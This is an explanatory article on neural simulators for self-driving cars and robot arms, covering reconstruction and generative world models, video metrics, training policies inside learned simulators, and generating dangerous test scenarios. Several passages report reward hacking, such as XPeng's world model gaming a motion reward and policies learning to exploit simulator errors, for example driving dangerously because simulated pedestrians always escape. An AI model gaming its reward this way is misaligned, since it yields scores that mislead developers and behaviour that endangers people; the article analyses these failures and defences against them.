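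NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* describes the company's NuRec platform as a way to turn driving logs into Gaussian scenes that are ready for simulation. NVIDIA has released more than 1,500 such scenes, each about 20 seconds long and recorded from six camera views.

The fitting corrects only the errors that show up in the recording. If a van was parked beside the crossing and its far side never appeared in any image, the fitting has no data for that side. A blob can also sit at the wrong distance and still cover nearly the right pixels in every recorded frame. When the policy steers two metres to the left of the recorded path, the van's far side comes into view and the misplaced blobs no longer line up with the surfaces they seemed to belong to. Basant and colleagues list blurred details, ghosting, missing content and floating fragments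 among the results.

They measured the effect by rendering the policies' closed-loop drives in both simulators. Close to the recorded path, the videos from NuRec and from their generative model were about equally realistic. Further away, NuRec's videos got worse quickly, while the generated ones changed much less.

Rendered images are worst far from the recorded path. A policy that drives well stays near that path, so a policy that sees the worst images has already made a mistake, and the images may cause another. Gao and colleagues found that rendering flaws did not explain the failed turns in their junction tests, but this may not hold for other scenes.

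Multiple recordings of the same street improve its reconstruction. To simulate longer trips, Baidu's team divides a region into overlapping blocks, with one for each junction and several for the roads between them. All recorded drives through a block contribute to the same geometry, while a separate setting for each drive stores its lighting and weather. Where blocks overlap, the renderer blends their images, giving more weight to the block whose own area is closer. The car can then take routes within the reconstructed region that no single drive covered from start to finish.

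### Generating the next images from the last ones

A generative world model is a video model that predicts the next frames from earlier ones and a description of what should happen, without needing a 3D copy of the street. OmniDreams is a diffusion model that starts from Cosmos, NVIDIA's general video model, and adds training on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. The finished version turns noise into a picture in only two steps.

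The model has four inputs:

- the first camera image of the scene
- a text prompt for weather, light and time of day
- a simple drawing of lane lines, crossings, signs and boxes around road users, as the camera would see them
- stored features of recent frames

The policy's action reaches the video model through the drawing. If the car brakes, it covers less ground, so the next drawing shows the crossing and the pedestrian's box further away than if it had kept its speed. The model has to generate a realistic street that matches the drawing. *X-World 1.6* (XPeng's GWM Team, 2026) also feeds the car's speed and the curvature of its path directly into the network.

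OmniDreams generates frames in blocks, 8 at a time for one camera and 16 for four. At 30 frames per second, 16 frames last 533 milliseconds, and a car at 40 km/h travels almost 6 metres in that time. AlpaSim needs the future positions of all road users before it can request a block, so the policy and the traffic model must set their paths for the whole block in advance. If a pedestrian steps out early in a block, the policy can't respond until the next one. In NVIDIA's standard tests with NuRec, the policy can revise its plan ten times a second.

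Speed depends heavily on the number of cameras. On a single GB300, a recent NVIDIA data-centre chip, the one-camera version produces 68 frames per second. The four-camera version produces 12 frames per second per camera on one chip and 105 per camera on sixteen chips.

Errors build up in a simulation because the model must continue video it generated itself, whereas in ordinary training the earlier frames are real. Any flaw in one block becomes part of the input for the next. *HorizonDrive* (2026) describes how small errors grow into visible artefacts, distorted geometry and finally changes in what the scene contains.

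The main remedy for drift is to train the model on its own output. Basant and colleagues let the model generate a long clip block by block, while a slower "teacher" model that processes the whole clip at once corrects it. They measured video realism with FVD, where lower is better. With a teacher trained on short clips, FVD rose from 109 in the first five seconds of a 20-second drive to 409 in the last five. A teacher trained on longer clips reduced the drift, but FVD still rose from 96 to 268.

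OmniDreams also keeps features only from the first image and roughly the last second of video. *ZYT-World* (2026) points out that when a car returns to a street whose features are no longer stored, the model generates the street again from its general knowledge of streets. A bakery on the corner could reappear as a bank. XPeng's team reports a similar limit in its own system, which can generate more than 30 seconds of video but may fail to restore things that were hidden for a long time.

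### Virtual cities

One way to keep a street from changing during a generated video is to give the video model a record of the street. X-World 1.6, released in November 2026, generates images for seven cameras and accepts the record as a point cloud, a set of Gaussian renderings or a few photographs. XPeng trained a separate model for each type of record. Engineers can then change the traffic while keeping the buildings and road of a real place, which XPeng calls Virtual City.

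A model given Gaussian renderings may copy the path they follow. XPeng's team therefore built about a million training examples in which the renderings follow one path through the scene and the real video follows another. The model has to take the appearance of the street from the renderings and the movement of the car from the video.

The new version also lets engineers set the position and colour of traffic lights. This required a separate part of the network, because a light covers few pixels and the model compresses four frames into one internal step. A light that turned red between the second and third frame could otherwise blur into a mixture of colours.

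X-World is much slower than OmniDreams. When 12 simulations shared a four-chip machine, it took a median of 8.7 seconds to generate each new set of seven images. The chips and image sizes differ, so the two models' speeds aren't directly comparable. Simulated time stops while the images are generated, so the delay doesn't disrupt the policy under test, but it makes long tests expensive.

Baidu's Apollo World, also from November 2026, generates data for ten cameras and four lidars together. Sensors with overlapping views exchange information inside the network, so a car that leaves one camera's view should enter the next with the same shape and colour. Baidu connected it to its robotaxis' driving software and simulated whole trips, including four routes from a hotel at Hong Kong's airport. The simulation doesn't reset between encounters, so a bad lane choice can still cause trouble a kilometre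 later. The paper includes images of these trips but doesn't report how well the software drove.

Waymo (2026) built its World Model by adapting Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model of interactive 3D environments, to produce camera and lidar data for Waymo's cars. Because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, the adapted model can simulate things that a fleet almost never records, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Engineers control the simulation through the car's actions, the layout of the scene and text. They can also replay a real encounter in which the car yielded and test whether it could safely have kept going. Waymo's announcement includes many examples but no measurements of how accurately the model responds.

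### Who moves the other cars

In both kinds of simulator, a pedestrian's behavior usually depends on step 4 of the loop. How realistic the pedestrian looks doesn't determine it.

Apollo World uses a learned model to simulate traffic. Each road user has a goal, and at every step the model selects that road user's next short movement from a list of 2,048 for its type, taking the tested car's action into account. The model was trained first on recordings, then on its own simulated traffic, and finally by reinforcement learning with penalties for collisions.

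Baidu's team tested its robotaxi software with these reactive road users and with replayed ones. In ordinary scenes, the share without a collision rose from 92.3% with replayed traffic to 98.9% with reactive traffic. In a second set, chosen for traffic conflicts, it rose from zero to 93.7%.

Some of the replayed collisions surely weren't the software's fault, because replayed cars never give way. But the reactive cars had been trained to avoid crashes, so they may also prevent collisions that the software's mistakes would otherwise have caused. In a separate offline test on busy scenes, the rate of collisions with the ego vehicle was 2.1% when the team made the other road users cautious and 15.6% when it made them aggressive. A safety score therefore means little unless the reader knows which setting the testers chose. The team says it still lacks a reliable way to tell a policy's errors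 from unrealistic behaviour by the simulated traffic.

### How the two kinds compare

| | Reconstruction simulator | Generative world model |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to a real event | High near the recorded path, lower further away | Plausible, but details missing from the inputs may differ from the real place |
| Freedom to change the scene | Engineers can move, remove or insert objects; new weather and unrecorded streets are hard | Weather, traffic, rare objects and whole places can change |
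| Other road users | Replay or a separate traffic model | Usually the same, though some models can invent movement |
| Sensors | Cameras and lidar | Cameras, and in some systems lidar |
| Cost | A multi-camera recording and a fitting run for each scene, then cheap rendering | Little preparation for each scene, but much more computing in every run |

A reconstruction is the natural choice for reproducing a particular near miss, as long as the policy stays close to the original path. A generative model is better suited to simulating what would have happened in snow, or with a different car at the junction.

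Basant and colleagues trained one version of OmniDreams to animate objects that appear in the first image but have no box in the drawing, such as an unusual animal. A collision check that compares boxes can't detect a crash with such an object unless an engineer adds a box for it, so the car could drive through the animal on screen and still get a perfect collision score.

Developers increasingly combine the two methods. Apollo World can use Gaussian renderings to guide its video model, and both Baidu and NVIDIA have trained generative models to repair flawed renderings. On Baidu's test scenes, these repairs lowered FVD from 579 to 209. The repaired image is still partly a guess, because the model fills gaps with whatever usually belongs there, and this could matter when the gap covers a road sign rather than a hedge.

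### Realistic video, wrong response

Researchers usually judge generated images by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network turns every real and every generated image into a list of numbers. FID then compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) does the same with short videos, so it also registers flicker and unnatural motion.

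Both measures compare collections of footage and ignore which action led to which video. Shuffling the action labels on a thousand generated clips, so that a command to accelerate came with a clip of hard braking, would not change FVD. A simulator that failed to respond to braking commands could therefore score well if its clips, taken together, looked like ordinary driving.

FVD is also a poor measure of whether the generated video contains the right objects. Basant and colleagues ran a standard vehicle detector on the output of several versions of OmniDreams. Between two stages of training, FVD worsened only slightly, from 26.8 to 31.7, but the detector's precision score fell from 0.378 to 0.221. They later gave the finished model a faster decoder, the part that turns internal features into pixels. FVD nearly doubled, from 24.8 to 45.4, while the detector's score fell only from 0.400 to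 0.376. The change between training stages was probably more serious for a driving policy than the change of decoder.

Comparing each generated frame with the real one avoids some of these problems but can favour blurry images. When Baidu's team left out a training term that encourages realistic texture, the repaired images matched the real ones more closely pixel by pixel, but their FVD worsened from 209 to 279.

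A more direct test is whether the video shows the movement that the policy commanded. XPeng's team used a network to estimate the car's motion from the video and rewarded the world model when the estimate matched the command. This reward led to reward hacking when used alone, so the team combined it with a score for visual quality.

The team also compared the paths that a driving policy predicted from generated videos with those it predicted from the corresponding real ones. The average distance between their endpoints was 20.9% smaller with X-World 1.6 than with version 1.0. Reviewers then judged how faithfully each version reproduced known driving failures, giving no credit for better-looking images. The new version did better in 19% of cases, about as well in 77.4% and worse in 3.6%. These results don't show how often either version reproduces a failure.

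*HelloWorld* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model that generates interactive images from a validated closed loop. The closed loop also needs a proper link from actions to vehicle motion, traffic that reacts, and measurements taken with a policy in the loop.

Even those measurements are most reliable where a recording exists. If the policy brakes a second later than the human driver did, there is no footage of what the street would have looked like, and nobody knows whether a pedestrian would have jumped back.

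## Training inside a learned simulator

A neural simulator produces an outcome even for situations that were never recorded, so a policy that trains in it can learn behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong.

Let J(π) be the average reward that policy π would earn in the real world, and Ĵ(π) the average it earns in the simulator. Training maximises the second, which is

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + [Ĵ(π) − J(π)]

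The term in brackets is the simulator's error for this policy. Training can raise the total by improving the policy's driving or by steering the policy towards situations where the simulator overestimates how well it drives.

Suppose the policy at the pedestrian crossing can either brake or continue. Braking is always safe but earns a reward of only 0.8 because the car makes less progress. Continuing earns 1 if the pedestrian escapes and 0 if the car hits them. If the car would hit the pedestrian 40% of the time in the real world, continuing earns 0.6 on average, so braking is better. But if simulated pedestrians jump back so reliably that the car hits only 5% of them, continuing earns 0.95 on average in the simulator, and the policy learns not to brake.

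The fault here is in the simulator, not the reward. With real pedestrians the same rule favours braking, and the scorer counts the simulated collisions correctly. To tell a simulator error from a reward error, engineers can carry out the policy's actions in a more accurate environment and score them with the same rule. If the bad behaviour still scores well, the reward is mis-specified, but if its score falls sharply, the simulator was wrong.

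A learned simulator is likely to make the error of showing pedestrians always escaping a collision. Drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before anyone gets hurt, so recordings contain few collisions. According to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), models trained on such data tend to reproduce the safe endings instead of following the dynamics of the scene. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues likewise found that models trained only on expert driving struggle to represent hazardous behaviour. A policy trained in such a simulator could exploit this error by driving dangerously, because the simulator would rarely show the resulting collisions.

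### Trial and error in reconstructed streets

A reconstruction simulator with replayed traffic doesn't have this bias, because the pedestrian keeps walking whatever the car does. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one to train a camera-based driving policy. From 2,000 hours of human driving, they chose 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision and rebuilt each as a Gaussian scene. They trained the policy in 3,968 of the scenes and kept 337 for testing.

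The reward consists of four penalties: for hitting a moving road user, hitting a static object, straying too far from the human driver's path, and turning too far from the human's heading. Any of these events ends the rollout immediately, because the simulator usually produces noisy images afterwards. The last two penalties also keep the policy where the images are reliable, but they penalise swerving even when it is the right choice.

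None of the four penalties rewards progress. The program measures deviation from the nearest point on the human's path, so a car that stops on the path is not penalized unless replayed traffic runs into it. Imitation presumably keeps the policy moving, since training alternates between reinforcement learning in the simulator and imitation of human drives. The mix of the two strongly affects how often the policy collides in the test scenes.

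| Reinforcement steps per imitation step | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% |
| 2 | 13.7% |
| 4 | 8.9% |
| 8 | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement only | 14.3% |

Gao and colleagues trained three other policies by imitation on the same amount of driving. Those policies collided in 27.0 to 34.1% of scenes, and RAD's collision rate was about a third of the lowest of those rates. A closer comparison is the imitation-only version of RAD, which had a collision rate that the full version reduced by about 60%.

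All these tests used the same kind of reconstruction as the training, again with replayed traffic. If the policy had learned to exploit a quirk of the renderer, or cars that never react, doing so would have raised its test scores too. None of the nine reported measures covers progress, so some of the safety may also come from hesitation.

### Making logged failures more dangerous

RAD trains on recorded traffic as it happened. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings as a starting point for rarer and more dangerous situations.

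1. They train a policy by imitation and run its plans against recorded traffic in a simple simulator of boxes and maps. Scenes where it collides or leaves the road go into the training set. This step found 5,340 scenes.
2. They rebuild these scenes with Gaussian splatting.
3. A second model generates new paths for all the other road users together. Engineers can give a car a destination that makes it cut in, or steer the paths towards a near collision, and so turn one scene into hundreds.
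4. The policy drives in these scenes, and reinforcement learning trains it on the hardest moments. A KL penalty holds it near the original policy, and ordinary recorded driving makes up part of the data.

The test used 288 rare scenes from a separate part of the data. A run succeeded if the car went four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

| Further training on | Success | Progress | PDMS in closed loop |
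|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.66% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Logs of common scenes | 69.63% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Logs of rare scenes | 73.35% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.20% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Closed-loop runs without the traffic model | 77.96% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| The full method | 88.89% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The full method cut the failure rate from 26% to 11%. Training on rare logs raised the open-loop score on these scenes from 47.1 to 59.2 without improving closed-loop success, which suggests that the policy needed to train on the results of its own actions. The synthetic replays came close to the full method on success, but the car made much less progress, so some of that gain probably came from hesitant driving. With the full method, the car made slightly more progress than under the starting policy, so hesitation doesn't explain that gain.

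These tests also ran in the simulator used for training. Its images degrade away from the recorded path, and its traffic model is weaker for pedestrians and cyclists than for cars. The method can't discover kinds of failure that never appear in the logs. Repeating the whole process tended to destabilise the policy, perhaps because the model, with 58 million parameters, was too small.

OpenDriveLab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, developed World Engine with Huawei. A larger trial used Huawei's driver-assistance system, with a starting policy that had already learned from about 80,000 hours of driving. In Huawei's closed-loop simulation, further training cut collisions with cars cutting in by 45.5% over 643 rare cases. In another 1,206 rare cases, collisions at junctions fell by 24.1% and those with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%. Over 10,986 ordinary cases, collisions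 with moving objects fell by 13.2% and those with static objects by 20.0%. The smaller gain for pedestrians and cyclists may reflect the weakness of the traffic model.

### Grasps that succeed only in the video

Reconstruction helps less with a robot arm, because the arm changes the scene by touching it. Many researchers instead train arm policies in a generative world model. They call the resulting rollouts "imagined" and systematic differences between imagined and real outcomes "hallucination".

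*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which the generated video contains a successful grasp but the real attempt fails. A small network decides from the generated frames whether the task is done, so even when it classifies the frames correctly, the policy can earn a reward for a grasp that doesn't work. Such errors grow because drift builds up in any long generated video, and because the policy changes during training until its movements no longer resemble those the video model was trained on.

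Jiang and colleagues tested their method, WoVR, on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks that stood in for the real world. The starting policy, trained on one demonstration per task, succeeded in 40.5% of attempts. Each method was then allowed 2,500 runs in LIBERO itself for each of four groups of tasks. GRPO applied directly to those runs raised success to 44.6%. WMPO, an earlier method that trains a video model on the runs and then trains the policy inside that model, reached 50.9%, and WoVR reached 69.5%. On real robots, with 30 trials per task, WoVR raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX Piper.

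Sharma, Sun and colleagues (*World-Gymnast*, 2026) compared a learned simulator with a conventional one. They trained one policy in a video model, used GPT-4o to judge whether each imagined run succeeded, and tested the policy on real robot arms about 50 times per task. They trained a second policy in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator that included replicas of the test setups.

| Task | Imitation | SIMPLER | World-Gymnast |
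|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Aubergine into the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Aubergine into the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The comparison is imperfect because the policy in SIMPLER finished most tasks too rarely to learn from a pass-or-fail reward, so it received partial credit instead. Even so, a policy can learn skills in a flawed video model that work on a real robot. Sharma and colleagues warn that policies may exploit hallucinated physics, and recommend rigorous checks before using them where safety matters.

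### Shorter imagined runs

The most direct defence against simulator errors is to give them less time to accumulate. In WoVR, Jiang and colleagues start some imagined runs from keyframes, which are recorded frames from shortly before the point where the policy usually fails. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, average success was 82.5% with keyframe starts and 79.7% without them.

One keyframe per task is less useful when a task has several difficult parts. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-armed robot to pack a phone, which takes about 70 seconds and has four stages: positioning the base of the box, placing the phone, turning and handing over the lid, and closing it. If a policy completes each of the first three stages 70% of the time, only about a third of full runs reach the fourth. In generated videos long enough to reach it, objects drifted or disappeared, and the simulator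 increasingly overestimated how often the policy would complete the later stages.

WoVR+ starts short runs from recorded frames at the beginning of every stage and rewards completion of that stage. Zhou and colleagues tested each version on the real robot 20 times, always from the beginning of the task.

| Training | Phones packed |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6 of 20 |
| Full runs, one reward at the end | 10 of 20 |
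| Full runs, a reward for each stage | 11 of 20 |
| Keyframe starts | 10 of 20 |
| Stage starts, as often as full runs reach each stage | 4 of 20 |
| Stage starts, equally often | 15 of 20 |

Short runs alone were not enough. When later stages got as few starts as they would in full runs, the policy reached the last stage 18 times and completed it 4 times. When all stages got equal starts, it reached the last stage 16 times and completed it 15 times. The improvement over imitation is fairly convincing, but with 20 trials the gap between 15 and 10 could be chance. On six other real tasks, the complete WoVR+ method raised average success from 39.2% to 55.8%.

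### Staying close to known behaviour

A learned simulator is most reliable for behaviour like that in its training data, which is a reason to penalise the policy for moving away from that behaviour. World Engine does this with a KL penalty, but none of the comparisons in the table above removes the penalty, so they don't measure its effect.

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of imitation in RAD. Adding one imitation step for every four reinforcement steps lowered collisions from 14.3% to 8.9%. This is good evidence that imitation helps the policy learn, but not that it stops the policy from exploiting the simulator's errors, because the test shared those errors. World-Gymnast dropped the KL penalty and still worked on real robot arms. Theory therefore supports this defence more than measurements do.

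Better evidence supports keeping exploration smooth. A policy has to vary its actions to discover better ones, but independent random changes to successive joint positions make the arm jitter, which the video model predicts badly. Zhou and colleagues applied one random shift to each short sequence of positions. On a simulated bottle-adjusting task, this raised success from 79% to 93%, while independent changes lowered it to 77%. On a second task the final results were closer, at 92% and 89%.

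### Discounting doubtful predictions

The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that unfiltered synthetic data can bias planners and that real safety gains probably require calibrated uncertainty estimates. These estimates would show how reliable each prediction is, so training could ignore the least reliable ones.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a network to provide such an estimate for robot video. They replayed recorded actions in the video model and compared the result with the true recording on depth, motion and visual content, plus a measure of image quality. From these comparisons the network learned to predict a hallucination score H between 0 and 1 without needing the true recording. The reward R then becomes

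R̂ = (1 − αH) × R

where α sets the strength of the discount. On 50 short clips that people had labelled, the network ranked a hallucinated clip above a sound one 94% of the time. Image quality alone managed only 31%, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture is no reason to trust a prediction.

With α = 0.3, the discount raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% on one group of LIBERO tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on another, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on a third. A stronger discount, α = 1, raised success on the third group to 66.2%, though choosing the strength by its test result overstates the benefit. On a real G1 robot, Chen and colleagues recorded 32 successes in 40 trials, compared with 29 for their version of WoVR and 27 for the starting policy, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

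A mild discount also solves only part of the problem. Suppose a group of four rollouts contains a real success with H = 0.1, a hallucinated one with H = 0.8, and two failures. With α = 0.3, the rewards are 0.97, 0.76, 0 and 0. The hallucinated success still gets a reward far above the group mean of 0.43, so GRPO reinforces it, though less than the real one.

### Refreshing the simulator with real data

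As the policy changes, engineers can run it in the real world and train the simulator further on the results. Jiang and colleagues did this once during WoVR's training. They built the first simulator from 1,500 runs of the starting policy, trained the policy in it, collected 1,000 runs of the improved policy and updated the simulator with them before continuing to train the policy.

Before the update, success in imagined runs could keep rising while true success lagged behind. Afterwards, the two agreed better. A control experiment tested the benefit of newer data while keeping the amount of real data at 2,500 runs. Average success on two groups of tasks was 77.5% when all the runs came from the starting policy and 82.5% when 1,000 of them came from the improved policy. Because of this control, the defence perhaps has the clearest support of those discussed here.

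Sharma and colleagues also updated their video model with about 100 real runs for each of four tasks, and success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 95%. This is weak evidence that the update helped, because in a separate experiment the policy closed the drawer every time after training without new real runs. In that experiment, they trained it on the opening images and instructions of the test tasks, and it generally got worse at other tasks.

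### Testing outside the training simulator

None of these defences shows whether a policy has exploited the simulator. Detecting that requires a test whose errors differ from the training simulator's. LIBERO is such a test for WoVR and HaWMPO because it computes physics and doesn't share the video model's mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found that extra instructions in training raised success from 74% to 81%, but they measured this in the same video model they used for training, so part of the gain may not exist on a real arm.

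*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* used real sensor data, recorded by a research van at staged pedestrian crossings, to check how well a world model guides the choice of action. Huawei's trial tested World Engine's policy on public roads in Shanghai. The policy needed no intervention over about 200 kilometres, whereas the starting policy needed one, when a car cut in. This is encouraging, but the distance is too short to establish an improvement. If the starting policy needs one intervention per 200 kilometres on average, it would still complete that distance without any about 37% of the time.

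## Generating dangerous test scenarios

In World Engine's Shanghai trial, a cut-in serious enough to need an intervention happened once every 200 kilometres. At that rate, encountering a thousand of them would take 200,000 kilometres of driving, and no two policies would face the same ones. Developers therefore generate dangerous situations in simulation. Their choice of method affects the fourth premise of the safety argument, that the test situations are the ones that matter.

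A safety-critical scenario is a test situation in which a collision or other serious harm is imminent unless the policy responds well. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang et al., 2026) sets three requirements for such a scenario. It must be dangerous, so that a car that doesn't react will probably crash. It must be plausible, with other road users moving as people do. And a competent driver must be able to avoid the crash, because we learn nothing about a policy from a crash that no driver could avoid.

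### A cut-in that nobody could avoid

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and another car moves into its lane at a steady 12 m/s. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² without any delay, the shortest gap at which braking prevents a collision is

d = (20 − 12)² / (2 × 8) = 4 metres

This is a special case of a formula in *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A driver who takes one second to react needs another 8 metres. If the other car also brakes at 8 m/s² as it enters the lane, even a driver who reacts instantly needs 16 metres.

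A program that chooses the gap between the ego vehicle and another car only to cause a collision will make it as small as it can, say two metres. Even under full braking, the ego vehicle then hits the other car in about 0.3 seconds. In that time, steering with a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² would move it less than 20 centimetres sideways. Good and bad policies all crash, so the test is no use for comparing them. If the gap is 8 metres and the other car holds its speed, a policy has half a second before it must brake fully, and the result depends on how quickly it reacts.

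### Editing a recorded scene

The most direct way to create a dangerous scenario is to take a recorded street scene and add a car where it could cause a collision. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2025) did this in an early closed-loop test of end-to-end planners, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. Its scenario types come from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars.

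1. They rebuilt 14 recorded drives, each about 20 seconds long, with a neural renderer.
2. They removed all moving road users and put one back as the threat. It stands in the ego vehicle's lane, approaches head-on in that lane, or crosses from the side.
3. They set the starting positions and speeds so that the two vehicles collide after about four seconds if the ego vehicle holds its speed and steering.
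4. They ran each scenario 100 times, with small random changes to the threat's position, heading and speed.

A run without a collision scores 5 points. Otherwise the score is 4 × max(0, 1 − vᵢ/vᵣ), where vᵢ is the impact speed and vᵣ is what it would have been without any reaction. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points.

The table shows how often two planners from 2023, UniAD and VAD, collided. The correction moves a finished plan away from places where the planner predicts other road users will be. The braking rule is a simple program that uses UniAD's detections and brakes for anything less than two seconds ahead.

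| Planner | Stationary | Head-on | From the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, uncorrected | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD, corrected | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, uncorrected | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD, corrected | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

The braking rule avoided most stationary vehicles, so UniAD had usually detected them and planned a path into them anyway. Poor rendering is unlikely to explain this, because replacing real images with rendered ones on the original drives raised UniAD's average planning error over three seconds only from 1.16 to 1.24 metres.

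Ljungbergh and colleagues argue that a planner that can't handle all these scenarios is unsafe. In the head-on scenarios, though, braking only softens the impact, and even the best planner crashed in almost three quarters of the runs. The argument that these crashes are avoidable is based on the four seconds of warning, not on a demonstration that a driver can avoid them. The test also has no pedestrians, because the renderer could handle only rigid objects. The threatening vehicle follows a fixed path whatever the ego vehicle does.

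### Changing one road user's behaviour

Designing scenarios by hand is slow, so many researchers let a program control the threat. They start with a model of ordinary traffic and push one vehicle's movements towards a collision. Cui and colleagues write the aim as choosing, at each step, the movement w that maximises

P(collision | w) × P(w)

The first factor measures danger, and the second measures how likely the movement is in ordinary traffic. The formula does not account for whether the ego vehicle could escape.

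*CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) identifies the road user whose behaviour kept a recorded scene safe, then changes that behaviour to create a dangerous counterfactual. In one example, a car on a side road waits for the ego vehicle to pass in the original scene but pulls out in the altered version.

The program chooses a vehicle by scoring each possible conflict. For two vehicles whose paths cross, it adds half a second to the difference in their arrival times, then divides their relative speed by the result. At a relative speed of 10 m/s, a car due to arrive 1.5 seconds after the ego vehicle scores 5, and one due 4.5 seconds after it scores 2. The traffic model then generates new movements for the highest-scoring vehicle while the program guides it towards the crossing point and reduces the difference in arrival times. All other road users respond as the traffic model predicts.

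In 100 nuScenes scenes, CounterScene produced collisions in 22.7% of cases over the longest horizon, 8 to 10 seconds. CCDiff, which Jing and colleagues treat as the strongest earlier method, reached 12.3%, and STRIVE reached 15.3%. CounterScene's vehicles also stayed closer to their recorded paths, at an average distance of 1.88 metres compared with 2.09 for CCDiff. On nuPlan recordings, CounterScene and CCDiff had the same collision rate, 40.2%, after seven seconds.

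The choice of vehicle affected plausibility more than danger. In a shorter test, when the program picked a vehicle at random, the collision rate fell only from 11.0% to 10.0%, but the average distance from the recordings rose from 0.72 to 1.02 metres. A poorly chosen vehicle apparently needs a more unusual manoeuvre to create a conflict. The reported measures don't show whether a competent driver could have avoided the collisions.

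### Leaving the policy a way out

SaFeR adds that requirement. Every half second, it chooses the threat's next movement in four steps:

1. A traffic model trained on Waymo's recordings gives a probability to each of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate.
2. The program keeps the 20 most probable ones.
3. A second network estimates, for each of these, whether the ego vehicle could still escape.
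4. Among the movements that leave an escape, the program picks the one that brings the threat closest. If none does, it picks the one that the network rates as least hopeless.

The network in step 3 approximates

V(s) = min over π of max over t of h(s_t)

where h is −1 while the two vehicles are more than 0.3 metres apart and 16 otherwise. The maximum finds the worst moment of a drive, and the minimum finds the policy π for which that moment is least bad. V is therefore −1 if some way of driving keeps the vehicles apart and 16 if none does.

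Cui and colleagues tested each method twice on 1,000 Waymo scenes. In the first test, the ego vehicle repeated its recorded drive without reacting, which measures how dangerous the generated scenarios are. In the second, a learned planner called Diffusion Planner drove the vehicle, and they counted how often it got through safely. In the table, SAFE-SIM steers a traffic model towards collisions, and ADV-BMT works backwards from a collision.

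| Method | Collision without a reaction | Solved by Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| SaFeR without step 3 | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |

The escape requirement lowered danger by 6.6 points and raised the share of solved scenarios by almost 34 points. Keeping 10 movements in step 2 reduced the collision rate to 20.3%. Keeping 100 raised it only to 80.5%, and the threat's speeds matched real driving much less well.

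The evidence does not fully support Cui and colleagues' conclusion that most of ADV-BMT's collisions are theoretically unavoidable. A scenario is solvable if Diffusion Planner gets through it without crashing, but a better driver might also avoid collisions that Diffusion Planner does not. The planner also drove in some of the simulations used to train SaFeR's escape network, which may favour SaFeR in this comparison.

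Ruan and colleagues use physics to judge whether a crash is avoidable. They estimate whether full braking and steering, with no reaction time, could still prevent it, and they search for situations where it could but the tested policy crashes anyway. They generated 100 scenarios involving left turns across oncoming traffic, using CARLA's built-in Autopilot as the tested policy, then ran other policies on the same scenarios. Autopilot crashed in 11% of them and TransFuser, a learned driver that uses raw sensor data, in 16%. A policy trained with PPO crashed in 88%. It receives only four numbers, one of which indicates whether a vehicle is in front, so it can hardly anticipate a car coming from another direction. A crash rate on generated scenarios is therefore a poor measure of their difficulty unless the tested policy is also reported.

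Training a policy on the scenarios also tests whether the crashes can be avoided. After Ruan and colleagues trained a policy on scenarios of each type, its average crash rate on unseen routes fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, so most of the earlier crashes were avoidable.

### Choosing the manoeuvre from crash records

A generator that searches only for collisions may find many versions of one crash and miss the kinds that are common on real roads. *CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses American crash records to decide which vehicle should create the hazard and how. It matches the road layout and the vehicles' positions to known types of crash, such as a leading car that brakes or a neighbouring car that changes lane. To count as supported by the records, a crash type must make up at least 0.5% of crashes on similar roads.

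The program fixes the vehicle, the manoeuvre and its timing before the run. In one cut-in, the chosen car starts moving sideways after 1.4 seconds and shifts 2.8 metres over the next 3.5 seconds. Every half second, the traffic model recalculates the car's exact path in response to the ego vehicle, but the manoeuvre keeps its original schedule. Without this rule, a cut-in could turn into another manoeuvre as soon as the ego vehicle braked.

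Jing and colleagues ran two learned and three rule-based planners through 200 scenes. Each cell gives the figure for CrashDojo first and SAFE-SIM second.

| Recordings and planners | Ego hits chosen car | Chosen car hits another vehicle | Chosen car partly off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, learned | 34.5% / 34.5% | 10.5% / 20.0% | 1.1% / 4.0% |
| nuPlan, rule-based | 9.7% / 9.7% | 18.7% / 26.0% | 1.8% / 5.2% |
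| nuScenes, learned | 20.5% / 11.5% | 12.0% / 16.0% | 23.7% / 30.5% |
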